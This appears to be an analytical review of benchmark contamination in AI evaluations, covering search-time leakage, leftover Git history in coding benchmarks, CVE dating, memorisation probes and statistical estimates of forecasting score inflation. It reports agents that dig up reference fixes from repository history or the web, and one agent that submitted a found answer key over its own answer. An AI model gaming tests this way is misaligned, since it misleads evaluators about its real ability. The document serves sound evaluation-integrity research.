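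Most of the tasks in *LEAP* are not forecasts. Of the 347 tasks, 190 come from GAIA and BrowseComp, two benchmarks of fixed questions that a person can answer by searching. Chen and colleagues gave these tasks an as-of date based on the version of the benchmark they used. The answers existed before that date, and copies of the answer keys may have been online too. A page can therefore have a correct date, pass the audit and still contain the answer.

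### Agents that find the benchmark's own answers

Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, a study by the data company Scale AI, looked for search-time contamination, which occurs when an agent's search turns up material from the benchmark itself that helps it answer. They ran three search agents from Perplexity on three benchmarks and checked whether the agents had retrieved a copy of the benchmark from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets.

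| Benchmark | Questions for which an agent retrieved a copy |
|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 3.4% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 1.0–1.2% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 1.9–4.2% |

In one case, an agent worked out an answer, compared it with the answer key it had found and submitted the key's answer instead. To rule out that these questions were simply easier, Han and colleagues reran them with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy dropped by about 15%. Even if that means percentage points, the total score on Humanity's Last Exam changes by only about half a point, which matters only when models' scores are very close.

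But Han and colleagues counted only copies on Hugging Face whose address contained the benchmark's name. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that this misses forums, exam websites and question banks. An address also doesn't show whether the page contains the answer. They distinguish between links to benchmark material, pages that contain the question or its source, and pages that contain both the question and the answer. They used a language model to identify the last kind.

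How often agents found the answers online varied greatly across six medical benchmarks. An agent called Tongyi DeepResearch found the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, an older benchmark of exam questions that many websites have copied. It answered about 97.5% of those questions correctly. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, another exam benchmark.

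The estimate that contamination raises scores by up to 4% is less convincing. It comes from 149 biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam and matches the gap between the agent's accuracy on all of them (24.8%) and on those where no link to benchmark material appeared (20.8%). But the agent found an explicit answer to only three of the 149 questions. Copying those answers could add at most two percentage points, and the rest of the gap may reflect differences between the questions.

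Many benchmark builders put a canary string in their files, a unique piece of text that lets developers recognise the benchmark and leave it out of training data. But Han and colleagues found copies from which other people had removed the string. Restricting access to the original doesn't stop someone who has access from uploading a copy.

A date filter set to the day before a benchmark's release should in principle exclude every copy of it. When Han and colleagues applied such a filter, scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA fell below those with unrestricted search. Blocking copies outside Hugging Face may explain part of the drop, but the filter also removed legitimate newer pages. It may not have removed every copy, since Perplexity's filter relies on page metadata and can let through pages without it.

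## Code repositories that still contain the later fix

Blocking the internet does not help if the later information is already in the files the agent receives. In coding benchmarks, those files often include the project's history. Most projects use Git, a program that records each change as a commit, with the changed lines, a date and a short message. To make a task like those in SWE-bench, a builder finds the commit that fixed a bug, restores the files to the commit just before it, called the base commit, and asks the model to fix the bug.

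Restoring the files changes only what is visible in the project folder. Git keeps the other commits in a hidden subfolder, including those made after the base commit. Suppose a programmer fixed a crash on 3 May with the commit message "Fix crash on empty file (#412)", where 412 is the bug report number. Even if the builder restores the files as they were on 2 May, an agent that searches the full history for "412" will find the fix and can copy it.

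Le, Shi and Xing (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* that how much history remains depends on how the builder fetched the code. A plain archive of the files usually has none, while a second working folder attached to an existing repository shares all of its history. They also saw agents search the web for the issue number and copy the fix, so a builder has to block access to the fix through both the repository history and the web.

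This leak differs from memorisation because the fix is in the test environment, not in the model's weights. A model can copy it even if its training ended years before anyone found the bug, so an early training cutoff gives no protection. But the benchmark's builder can delete the later commits, and can usually tell from the log of the agent's commands whether the agent looked at them, neither of which is possible with something the model learned in training.

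### Scores with and without the later history

In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) compared several harnesses, the software through which a model runs commands and edits files. Of their 350 tasks, 300 come from SWE-bench-Multilingual, which covers languages other than Python. When they inspected these tasks by hand, they found that the containers (packaged copies of a project and the software needed to run it) still held the commits with the reference fixes. The code that built the containers removed later history only for Python projects. For the others, it removed the link to the online repository but left the local history intact. Some task descriptions also mentioned the number of the pull request, the proposal through which the fix entered the project, which gave agents a term to search for.

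Zheng and colleagues then deleted everything after the base commit and ran eight models on the 300 tasks with the same harness, OpenClaw. None scored higher than before the cleanup. Claude Opus 4.7's score fell the most, by 8.0 percentage points, or 24 tasks. Kimi 2.6's fell by 5.0 points and Qwen 3.6-flash's by 2.0.

They ran each model only once in each condition, and agents do not solve exactly the same tasks every time. Results from a different benchmark, SWE-Bench-Pro, give an idea of how much scores vary by luck. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories*, report that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 57.45% of its tasks on an average attempt and 63.10% in at least one of two attempts. If p is a model's chance of solving a given task, the difference between these figures is the average of p(1 − p), which is the variance due to luck:

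standard deviation of the difference between two runs = √(2 × 0.0565 / 300) ≈ 1.9 points

With 300 tasks of this kind, two runs under identical conditions would therefore differ by less than 3.8 points about 95% of the time. For Qwen3-Coder Next, a less consistent model, the limit would be 5.6 points. The 8.0-point fall is well above both limits, the 5.0-point fall is above only the first, and the 2.0-point fall could easily be chance.

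None of the eight models scored higher after the cleanup, a result with a probability under 1% if the cleanup had no effect. This assumes that nothing else changed between the two rounds of runs, since any other change could have lowered all eight scores together.

Gupta and colleagues found the same leak in the public containers of SWE-Bench-Pro, which has 731 tasks. They compared pass rates in the public containers and in sanitized ones, and report that the leak inflates the scores of affected models by up to 6.9%. This could mean percentage points, which would be close to the largest fall in Claw-SWE-Bench, or a share of the score, in which case a model that scores 57% would lose a little under 4 points. Either would be hard to explain by chance, because the 95% intervals, from five runs of each model, extend only 1.3 to 1.6 points on each side. But 6.9% is the maximum, so it is a poor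 guide to how much a typical model gains.

Gupta and colleagues still take their main results from the public containers, which matters when they compare those results with developers' published scores. Qwen3-Coder Next scored 57.75% in their tests, while its developer reports 44.3%. They attribute such high scores to their harness, but leaked fixes could explain part of the 13-point difference. Even if this model was the most affected, the leak would account for only about half of the difference.

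### How often agents came across the fix

A fall in the score does not show how often agents used the history, because an agent may look up a fix for a bug it could have solved anyway. For *DISTDEBUG-BENCH*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead searched the agents' logs for traces of the leak. Their benchmark has 120 bugs from 11 distributed systems, which are programs, such as databases, that run on many computers at once. The agent has to identify the lines that caused a failure but does not have to repair them.

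In early experiments, Jiang and colleagues noticed that agents were searching for the later commits and retrieving the fixes. The folder names also contained the original issue number. The researchers removed the later commits and gave the folders neutral names. They also wrote a program that flags an attempt if the hidden issue number appears in the agent's visible reasoning, commands or command output. Each model made three attempts at each bug, or 360 in total.

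| Model | Later commits | Flagged attempts | Matches in output | Matches in commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | present | 102 (28.3%) | 1,007 | 16 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | present | 8 (2.2%) | 88 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | removed | 4 (1.1%) | 22 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | removed | 4 (1.1%) | 22 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | removed | 3 (0.8%) | 10 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The drop from 102 to 4 for GPT-5.4 is far too large to be luck, but it does not mean that GPT-5.4 copied the answer in 102 attempts. Nearly all the matches were in output, and a command that prints the name of the current folder would have produced a match while the name still contained the issue number. Renaming the folders therefore removed some flags that had nothing to do with the history. Jiang and colleagues don't report how much the leak changed the scores, so the figures cannot be compared with the falls in Claw-SWE-Bench.

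The first two rows show that the same leftover history can affect models very differently. If one model tends to search the history and another does not, the leak can change their ranking as well as raise their scores.

Another result suggests that the cleanup worked. For two of the harnesses, the agent's instructions included the issue number. In 34 of 1,440 attempts, the agents used it to search the project, but none found any information about the fix.

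Jiang and colleagues sensibly discard every flagged attempt and run it again, but the program detects only the issue number. It could miss an agent that finds the fix by searching for a function name if the number never appears.

### When a fix became public

Even with the later commits removed, a model may have learned about the bug in training, depending on when the information became public. In *CheckerBench*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to check for this in 300 tasks based on security flaws from the CVE list, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. As part of the task, the agent receives the fix and has to write a checker, a program that scans code for flaws of the same kind. But already knowing about the flaw or an existing checker could give a model an unfair advantage.

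He and colleagues keep a ledger with separate entries for several dates:

- the publication of the CVE record
- the date of public disclosure, if the organisation that issued the record states one
- other dated public events
- evidence of when the patch or a checker for the flaw was published.

They do not accept the date on which someone discovered the flaw or reserved its CVE number, because neither event makes anything public. For the same reason, they do not rely on Git's timestamps alone. Git takes the time from the programmer's own computer, and the programmer may keep the commit private for weeks, as often happens with security fixes. A timestamp can also be later than the fix's first publication, because Git records a new time if the programmer publishes a fix for discussion and then reworks the commit. Anyone can also set the timestamps by hand.

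One of the tasks concerns a flaw in the eBPF library of Cilium, a networking project. The project publicly merged the fix on 27 May 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May, and the CVE record appeared on 3 June. Dating the flaw by its CVE record makes it seem newer than the model, even though the fix was public a day before the model's release. It is very unlikely that Anthropic trained the model on a fix from the previous day, but the same dating mistake could matter if the gap were longer. For 48 of the 300 tasks, the CVE record itself mentions a public event from before its publication, and there may be earlier ones that it does not mention.

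He and colleagues compare these dates with the models' release dates, which they state are not training cutoffs. A release date is easier to document than a cutoff, and safer to rely on because a model can't have learned from anything published after its release. But a flaw published two months before the release may still be too recent for the training data, so a task dated before the release has not necessarily leaked.

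This boundary leaves almost no tasks. Three CVE records are newer than Claude Opus 4.8, one is newer than GLM-5.2, and none is newer than any of the other five models. He and colleagues planned to compare scores on older and newer tasks, as LiveCodeBench does for programming problems, but no task is newer than all seven models. They also have not finished checking when every patch and checker became public, so they do not certify any task as unseen based on its CVE date.

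### Testing for memory of the bugs

When dates cannot separate new tasks from old ones, researchers can test whether a model recognises the material. He et al. did this with two models on 100 of their tasks. They compared the original tasks with a version that had reworded text and another that also had renamed functions and variables. Separately, they showed the models the code from before the fix and asked for the vulnerability's CVE number.

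| Model and measure | Original | Reworded | Reworded, names changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, tasks solved | 43 | 42 | 39 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, CVE numbers recalled | – | 10 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, tasks solved | 55 | 54 | 52 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, CVE numbers recalled | – | 8 | 1 |

The models' recall of CVE numbers is good evidence that they had learned about some of these flaws, since a model could hardly guess an exact number. Changing the names removed most of this recognition but lowered the number of solved tasks by only two or three. He et al. conclude that recognising a flaw helps only a little.

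That may be right, but the experiment is too small to establish it. Each model attempted each version of a task once. If luck alone changed the result on 15 of the 100 tasks, a difference of seven points in either direction would not be unusual. A model may also have memorized how a flaw works without memorizing its number, and changing the names may not stop it from using what it memorized.

Jiang and colleagues used closed-book probes, in which the model has to answer without the repository, tools or internet access. They left out the 54 bug reports that name the faulty file or function, because a model could repeat the name. For the other 66, GPT-5.4 had to say where the fault was. The table shows the average share of the correct files and functions it named.

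| What GPT-5.4 received | Files | Functions |
|---|---|---|
| Bug report and repository | 76.0% | 46.7% |
| Bug report with issue number | 43.9% | 17.1% |
| Bug report without issue number | 42.7% | 21.1% |
| Project name and issue number only | 0% | 0% |

The model did no better when it had the issue number, and it found nothing when it had only the project name and number. In another test, it failed in all 360 attempts to recover the exact issue number from a report. The model therefore probably can't recall a memorised fix by its issue number.

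The 21.1% of functions that GPT-5.4 named without seeing any code are harder to interpret. The reports contain clues, such as the names of related components, and the model has probably learned how these well-known projects are organised, which would be legitimate background knowledge. But the description of a failure could also trigger recall of the fix, which the model may have memorised without its number. The probes cannot distinguish between these explanations. Repeating them on similar bugs reported after the model's release would be a useful control. If the model named about the same share of the correct functions, memory of the fixes would probably not be contributing much.

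The large improvement with the repository shows that reading the code helps, but it does not rule out memory. A model with a vague memory of the fix might need to see the code to point to the right lines.

Jiang and colleagues also checked whether models did better on older bugs, which have had more time to spread across the web, and found almost no relationship. For GPT-5.4, the correlation between a bug's age and the share of faulty code blocks the model found was −0.03. Across 13 models, the correlation ranged from −0.11 to 0.06. This is some evidence against a large effect of memory. But if nearly all the bugs were public before the models' training cutoffs, the models could have learned the newer bugs as well as the older ones.

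### What SWE-Time checks before a test

Some tasks need a repository's Git history, which rules out the simplest protection, deleting all of it. *SWE-Time* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents understand how a project changes over time, with 1,661 cases from 65 repositories. In one task, the agent has to find the commit that broke a feature. It receives the history up to a cutoff commit chosen from the date of the bug report. In the other, the agent reads a request for a change and predicts which of the project's automated workflows the change would trigger. It receives only the files from before the change, with no Git history.

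Their precautions are a good example of current practice. They edit the bug reports and requests to remove anything that gives away the answer. When they package a case, automated checks confirm that the history is intact up to the cutoff and that no later evidence is included. They restrict network access while the agent works. A person also reviews every case for indirect leaks, such as a sentence in a bug report that hints at the solution, which a program that checks commits can miss.

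A scan of the agents' logs would be worth adding because it can reveal leaks that agents found but the builder did not anticipate, which checks on the package would miss. DistDebug-Bench used such a scan, which still flagged a few attempts after the cleanup.

These precautions also don't prevent the model from using what it remembers from training. For the first task, Xiao and colleagues selected public bug reports in which developers had already identified the commit at fault. They removed that part of each report before giving it to the agent, but the model may have been trained on the original page. Even a rough memory of the change, without the commit's 40-character identifier, would be enough to find the commit in the history that the agent is supposed to search.

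## ForecastBench and the size of the score inflation

Date checks can show which answers a model might have read in training, but not how much reading them raised its score. Zhang and Stadie tried to measure this on forecasting questions, which suit the purpose because each has a dated outcome and a crowd forecast to compare with the model's.

### Questions without answers, until they resolve

Karger and colleagues designed ForecastBench to rule out leakage through training. In the original design, a new set of 1,000 questions comes out every second Sunday. Some come from forecasting platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus, others from data series such as share prices or counts of protests. Developers get the questions 24 hours before the forecasts are due, which leaves too little time to answer them by hand. Until a platform question resolves, a forecast's provisional score is its squared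 distance from the crowd's latest forecast.

The margins on this benchmark are small. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gave the best model, GPT-4.5, a Brier score of 0.101 and superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting tournament records, a score of 0.081. Models were improving by about 0.016 a year. By July 2026, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several systems had probably caught up, though many of the confidence intervals overlap. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts all date from a single round in 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the objection is fair, and the institute plans a new round.

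Other claims of parity with superforecasters come from backtests. *AI forecasting in 2026* argues against trusting them because many of the papers report leakage in their own pipelines. A score inflation of 0.02 would have been enough to close the gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters.

ForecastBench protects against leakage only until a question resolves. After that, testing a newer model on the question is an ordinary backtest.

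### A check that clean models fail

The usual test for leakage through training compares a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff. If the model scores higher on the older questions, researchers suspect that its training data contained some of the answers.

Zhang and Stadie tried this kind of comparison where memory of the outcomes could not be the cause. From ForecastBench's archive they took 1,646 yes-or-no questions from forecasting platforms that resolved between July 2024 and July 2026. For each of five leading models, they kept only the questions that resolved at least 30 days after its stated cutoff. They gave the models no search tool and scored each forecast against the crowd's:

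score = (crowd forecast − outcome)² − (model forecast − outcome)²

A positive score means that the model beat the crowd.

They then split each model's questions at the median resolution date. GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 all did significantly better on the older half, by 0.044 to 0.061. Models improve by 0.016 a year, so these differences equal about three or four years of progress. An auditor using the standard check would have suspected all four models of memorising the answers.

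The fifth model, MiniMax-M3, had a gap of 0.017, which was not significant. But its cutoff is January 2026, so its questions covered only a few months. When Zhang and Stadie restricted the questions for all five models to those months, every gap was between 0.001 and 0.017, and none was significant. GPT-5.5's gap fell from 0.061 to 0.008. The size of the gap therefore depended mainly on how long a period the questions covered.

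Zhang and Stadie attribute the gaps to the recency effect. If a model's training data end in December 2025, they will include the candidates and latest polls for an election in January 2026, but may not even include the candidates for an election that July. The model will therefore forecast the January election better, even though it has seen neither result. Training data also tend to cover recent periods more densely, so the information a model legitimately has is most useful for predicting events just after its cutoff and steadily less useful for later ones.

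Besides recency, changes in the questions or in the crowd's accuracy could also contribute, because the score is relative to the crowd. A model may also have read news from after the crowd's forecast but before its own cutoff. This is a form of temporal leakage, though Zhang and Stadie do not count it if the question resolves after that cutoff. But none of these explanations involves remembering the answer, which the check is supposed to detect.

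### Why more questions do not help

A backtest yields one measured loss for the questions that resolved before the cutoff, and two unknowns determine it:

measured Brier score = honest Brier score − inflation

The honest score is what the model would have achieved with only legitimate knowledge. Zhang and Stadie prove that one cannot separate this score from the inflation using forecasts and outcomes alone. Their proof assumes only that leakage does not worsen the average score and that outcomes from after the cutoff cannot leak. It places no limits on how legitimate knowledge varies over time.

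Suppose a model scores 0.15 on the older questions and 0.22 on the newer ones. Recency may explain the whole difference, with the model scoring 0.15 on the older questions without remembering any answers, or the model may be one that would score 0.22 on both sets without memory, which improved its older result by 0.07. Both explanations predict the same forecasts.

The inflation can lie anywhere from 0 to 1 minus the measured score, here from 0 to 0.85. At the upper end, the model without leakage would have been certain and wrong on every question, which is absurd, but the scores alone don't rule it out. If we assume that without leakage the model would do no worse than always answering 50%, the upper end falls to 0.10. This lower limit relies on an outside assumption and is still five times the gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters.

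Asking 10,000 more questions would make the measured score of 0.15 more precise. It would not narrow the range of possible inflation, because every split of that score between performance without leakage and inflation would fit the new data equally well.

The theorem also applies to a model that passes the usual check. If the older questions are harder for the model, memory can raise its score on them just enough to match its score on the newer ones.

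### What half a memory is worth

Partial memories of the outcome improve forecast scores more than one might expect. Let h be the forecast without the memory, Y the outcome (0 or 1), and w the fraction of the distance from h to Y that the memory moves the forecast, so w is 0 if the memory has no effect and 1 if recall is complete. The improvement can be derived in four steps.

1. The model's forecast is P = (1 − w)·h + w·Y.
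2. Its distance from the outcome is P − Y = (1 − w)·(h − Y).
3. Squaring this gives its Brier score, (1 − w)²·b0, where b0 = (h − Y)² is the honest Brier score.
4. The saving is b0 − (1 − w)²·b0 = b0·w(2 − w).

In the earlier example, a vague memory of headlines raises a forecast from 0.4 to 0.7 for an event that happens. This is half the distance to 1, so w = 0.5, and the Brier score falls from 0.36 to 0.09. The drop of 0.27 is 75% of the drop that perfect memory of the outcome would produce. Even a w of 0.3 produces 51% of the full drop. Because the Brier score squares the error, the first movement towards the truth reduces the score the most.

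The reduction in score also depends on how wrong the honest forecast was. If the honest forecast had been 0.9, b0 would be 0.01 and the same half-memory would lower the score by 0.0075. Leakage therefore matters most for outcomes that surprised people and were well covered in the training data. The share of contaminated questions is a poor measure of the inflation, since a benchmark could contain many leaked answers that were obvious anyway.

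The formula assumes that leaked information moves the forecast towards the outcome and not past it. This holds when the model remembers the result, but other leaked evidence can move the forecast away from the outcome. In the nuclear example, a model that knows of eleven months without a detonation will lower its forecast. If someone had detonated a weapon in December, the leaked information would have made the model's score worse, and the formula would need a negative w for that question.

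For a single question, some w between 0 and 1 fits any forecast between h and Y, so the formula does little more than restate the assumption. It becomes a real prediction only when researchers estimate w separately and apply it across many questions.

It is also specific to the Brier score. For a coding task scored pass/fail, Zhang and Stadie derive an inflation of w·(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of solving the task without memorisation and w is now the chance that it reproduces a memorised solution. A model that reproduces the solution half the time therefore gets only half the inflation of one that always does.

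### Bringing in a date or a second model

Since the scores alone are not enough, Zhang and Stadie add outside information in two ways.

One method, called a regression discontinuity, compares a model's performance on questions that resolved just before its training cutoff with its performance on those that resolved just after. Legitimate knowledge should fade gradually, whereas memory of outcomes should stop at the cutoff, so a sharp drop there is evidence of leakage. The periods compared were often 90 days on each side, which is long enough for fading knowledge to explain some of the difference, so the tests on deployed models also subtract the change in other models or forecasts.

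The method works only if performance without leakage would not jump at the cutoff. A sudden change in the kind of questions or a wrong cutoff date would make the estimate unreliable. The method can also miss leakage. Web pages about the last weeks before the cutoff may appear too late to be included in the training data, and some questions that resolve just after the cutoff are practically decided before it, such as a court case after closing arguments. Both make the jump smaller. Even an accurate estimate applies only near the cutoff. Extending it to older questions requires knowing how performance without leakage would have changed over the whole period.

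The other method uses a control model whose training ended before any of the questions resolved. Its training data cannot include the outcomes, so any difference between its scores on older and newer questions must have causes other than leakage. Subtracting that difference from the tested model's difference leaves the inflation. This method, called difference-in-differences, can estimate inflation over the whole set of older questions.

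Without leakage, the control's performance has to change over time in the same way as the tested model's, though the control need not be equally good. This is hard to arrange because a model trained later has fresher knowledge. In Zhang and Stadie's comparison, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B did better on older questions than on newer ones by 0.060. GPT-5, the control they had chosen in advance, did better by 0.040, which leaves 0.020 as possible leakage. When they substituted GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose knowledge ends in 2021 and was well out of date for both periods, the estimate rose to 0.055. A control that is too old can thus make the ordinary benefit of fresher knowledge look like leakage, while a mismatch in the other direction hides leakage.

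### Twins with planted answers

Zhang and Stadie tested whether these methods recover a known amount of leakage by deliberately leaking outcomes to a model. They took two copies of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base and, training only a small set of added weights, trained both on the same 95 million tokens of Wikipedia text. They mixed in news-style documents about forecasting questions that had resolved before an invented cutoff in April 2026. Both copies received the same documents, except that only one copy's versions stated the outcomes.

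Both twins could therefore gain the same recent knowledge, but only one could memorise answers. Zhang and Stadie used 988 questions, leaving out those the original model already answered confidently and correctly. They randomly assigned each question to 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 documents.

Inflation rose with every increase in the number of training documents about each question. With no documents it was −0.003, indistinguishable from zero. One document improved the Brier score by about 0.01, 16 improved it by about 0.04 and 64 by 0.063. A single article in the training data can therefore improve the score by half the gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters, at least when training is this concentrated.

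Recent knowledge also helped a good deal without the answers. On questions covered by the documents, the twin trained without the outcomes beat the untrained model by 0.036, and including the outcomes added another 0.024 on average. Treating the whole 0.060 improvement as leakage would therefore overestimate the effect of leakage by a factor of 2.5.

The results partly support the formula. Zhang and Stadie sorted the questions into five groups by the clean twin's error. At 64 documents, inflation rose from 0.010 in the easiest group to 0.128 in the hardest. They estimated w from how far the documents moved the forecasts and used it to predict the inflation in each group. The prediction fell within the confidence interval for four of five groups at 16 documents and three of five at 64. It was much too high for the hardest group, where the model made less use of the documents.

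That sorting uses the outcomes, however, so an unlucky forecast by the clean twin both places a question in a hard group and increases the measured inflation. When Zhang and Stadie sorted the questions by the crowd's uncertainty instead, the pattern disappeared. At 64 documents, inflation was 0.068 in the two more certain thirds and 0.053 in the least certain third, where the formula predicted 0.127. They still regard the formula as confirmed but say it overestimates inflation for hard questions. I would make a weaker claim, that the formula explains why scores have more room to improve when outcomes are surprising but does not reliably predict which questions will be most inflated.

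The jump method found the planted leakage. Performance dropped by 0.052 at the invented cutoff for the twin with the answers, but by only 0.012 for the clean twin. A test at a date 120 days earlier found nothing.

But the jump of 0.052 is about twice the true average inflation of 0.024. One reason is that 83% of the planted outcomes were "no", which biased the twin towards "no" on every question. This hurt its score little on the older questions, where few events had happened, but more on the newer ones, where 35.5% had. The jump therefore combined a gain from memory before the cutoff with a loss from this bias after it. Zhang and Stadie interpret a jump in a deployed model as the total effect of contamination around the cutoff, not as the number of points to subtract from its score.

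The twins received their documents late and in concentrated form, which is not how ordinary pretraining works. To check that the effect of dose was not specific to this setup, Zhang and Stadie reanalysed Hubble, a set of models that other researchers had trained from scratch with test questions deliberately inserted up to 256 times. Compared with a clean twin, the larger model gained 1 percentage point in accuracy from one copy, 21 points from 16 copies and 40 points from 256. The 1-point gain could reflect differences between the groups of questions, but the larger gains could not. Hubble's questions have no dates, so the reanalysis cannot help separate leakage from recency.

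### Models in actual use

Zhang and Stadie then applied both methods to deployed models. The table gives the estimated inflation and the smallest effect that each test would detect 80% of the time. The jump tests use each model's own cutoff and subtract the change in two models with later cutoffs, MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7. The tests with a clean control use GPT-5 as that control and compare questions from before and after July 2025.

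| Model | Method | Estimate | 95% interval | Detection limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | jump | −0.009 | −0.055 to 0.055 | 0.077 |
| Kimi K2.6 | jump | 0.022 | −0.092 to 0.066 | 0.111 |
| GPT-5.4 | jump | −0.051 | −0.130 to 0.007 | 0.098 |
| GPT-5.5 | jump | 0.034 | −0.007 to 0.070 | 0.053 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | clean control | 0.020 | −0.063 to 0.074 | 0.098 |
| Kimi K2.6 | clean control | −0.016 | −0.058 to 0.010 | 0.047 |
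| DeepSeek-V3.2 | clean control | −0.034 | −0.088 to −0.000 | 0.062 |
| GLM-4.7 | clean control | −0.031 | −0.076 to −0.002 | 0.052 |
| MiniMax-M3 | clean control | −0.000 | −0.039 to 0.026 | 0.046 |

None of these tests showed significant inflation. The two significantly negative results probably mean that GPT-5 was an imperfect control for those models, since leakage could produce such results only if it made the forecasts worse overall.

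Six of the nine tests have detection limits above 0.052, the jump that the planted answers produced in the twin experiment. Those tests could easily have missed leakage that heavy.

Some of the tests also have weaknesses that adding questions would not fix. The developer of Qwen3.5 gives its cutoff only as 2026, so the model could have memorised outcomes from both before and after July 2025. If memorisation helped equally in both periods, the comparison would not detect it. For DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M3, Zhang and Stadie checked whether performance changed in step with GPT-5's after all of the cutoffs, when no model could have memorised the outcomes. The data were too noisy to exclude a mismatch large enough to hide an inflation of 0.05.

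### The signal for GPT-5.5

The effect is clearer for GPT-5.5, which was measured against a better reference. ForecastBench keeps forecasts that models submitted before the outcomes were known, so these forecasts cannot contain remembered outcomes. Zhang and Stadie compared GPT-5.5's answers to old questions with the archived forecasts of two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5's advantage over them dropped by 0.078 (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124) at its December 2025 cutoff.

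This is more than twice the 0.034 in the table for the same model and date. The difference makes sense because the table's reference models have cutoffs in January 2026 and may have memorised some of the same outcomes. Subtracting their scores would then remove part of GPT-5.5's inflation.

The result is reasonably robust to the choice of window and cutoff date. The drop is 0.087 with 60 days on each side of the assumed cutoff and 0.061 with 120. Moving the cutoff 30 or 60 days later reduces the drop by almost exactly as much as expected from a single jump on 1 December. Moving the cutoff earlier is less informative, because few questions remain before the new date.

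The main weakness is the small number of older questions, 60 against 339 newer ones. I also suspect that the intervals are too narrow, because the same kind of comparison produced significant jumps at dates that were not the model's cutoff. For GPT-5.5 it produced a jump of 0.030 in April 2026, four months after the cutoff, and for DeepSeek-V3.1 it produced jumps of 0.045 and −0.039. The largest of these false alarms, across all window lengths, was 0.048. The signal for GPT-5.5 is well above that, so leakage is still the most likely explanation, but its size is uncertain.

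The figure of 0.078 is also a jump, not an average. It would correspond to an average inflation of about 0.036 if the ratio from the twin experiment applied, but that ratio may not apply here, and Zhang and Stadie do not give a corrected score for the model.

### An older case on LiveCodeBench

A series of null results could also mean that the method fails on real models. Zhang and Stadie therefore tried it on LiveCodeBench, where earlier research had reported contamination. LiveCodeBench is a collection of dated problems from programming contests. Its developers keep adding new problems so that users can test a model on those published after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie used 1,055 problems and the published success rates of two models from 2024, with newer models as the reference.

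GPT-4o's success rate fell by 9.0 percentage points more than the reference models' at its October 2023 cutoff. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell by 9.5 points more at its April 2024 cutoff. Neither model had a significant drop at any other date tested, including the other model's cutoff. This is good evidence that the method can find leakage in practice, but both models are outdated, and their figures don't apply to current models.

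GPT-4o's result is firmer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. The estimate for GPT-4o stayed between 8.4 and 10.0 points whether the comparison covered 100 or 300 days on each side, although it was significant only when the comparison covered at least 160. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's result became marginal when Zhang and Stadie accounted for problem difficulty.

Results for four newer models were less consistent. GPT-5 Mini and Kimi K2 showed essentially no effect. DeepSeek-V3 had a borderline fall of 5.1 points at its cutoff but larger falls at earlier dates. GPT-5 had a significant change of 11.9 points in the opposite direction. Zhang and Stadie attribute this to a failed control, because the reference models' success rates changed over time differently from GPT-5's. If they are right, the error is larger than either effect found for the 2024 models, so estimates can depend heavily on the choice of reference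 models.

They also tried to convert GPT-4o's jump into an average correction for all the older problems. The correction for the August 2024 version ranged from −10.5 to 17.2 points, depending on the curve they used to extend its performance without leakage back in time. They sensibly report only the jump.

### What a smooth curve can hide

Many benchmark builders still plot scores against time and take a smooth curve as a good sign. In *InteractBench*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested models on 322 programming problems in which the program must ask a judge a limited number of questions to get hidden information. To look for contamination, they calculated each model's average success rate on problems from a given year or later, then moved that year forward. For six models, the averages changed gradually. They conclude only that no single sharp cutoff date explains the scores.

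Even that is hard to establish with this kind of average. Suppose a benchmark has the same number of problems from each year from 2016 to 2025. A model solves 50% of the problems from 2024 and 2025, but 60% of the earlier ones because it has memorized some of them. Its success rate on problems from a given year or later would be as follows.

| Problems from | 2016 on | 2018 on | 2020 on | 2022 on | 2023 on | 2024 on |
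|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 58.0% | 57.5% | 56.7% | 55.0% | 53.3% | 50.0% |

The true ten-point drop happens all at once, but the averages spread it over several years. Plotting each year separately would show the drop much more clearly. Neither plot would help if a model had memorised problems from every year in the benchmark, because there would be no uncontaminated period for comparison. By Zhang and Stadie's theorem, even a flat yearly curve could contain leakage that is offset by a change in the model's performance without leakage.

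The wording of the questions can also determine whether a drop appears. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev et al., 2025; ACL 2026) used OpenAI's o4-mini to turn theorems from mathematics and physics papers into 1,643 multi-step problems. The papers covered 26 months around the training cutoffs of eight models. The models scored an average of 2.2 percentage points higher on problems from papers published after their cutoffs, although they would be expected to do better on the older papers if they had benefited from reading them.

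The researchers then removed terms from the abstracts of 400 of the papers and asked three of the models to fill in the gaps. This time the models did worse on the newer papers, by 0.7 to 2.3 points. On papers from an earlier study, three other models did worse by 3.5 to 5.3 points. Memory of the original text would produce this pattern, because it helps more with filling in a missing term than with solving a newly written problem. But recency could also produce it, since a model knows more of the vocabulary a field was using just before the model's cutoff.

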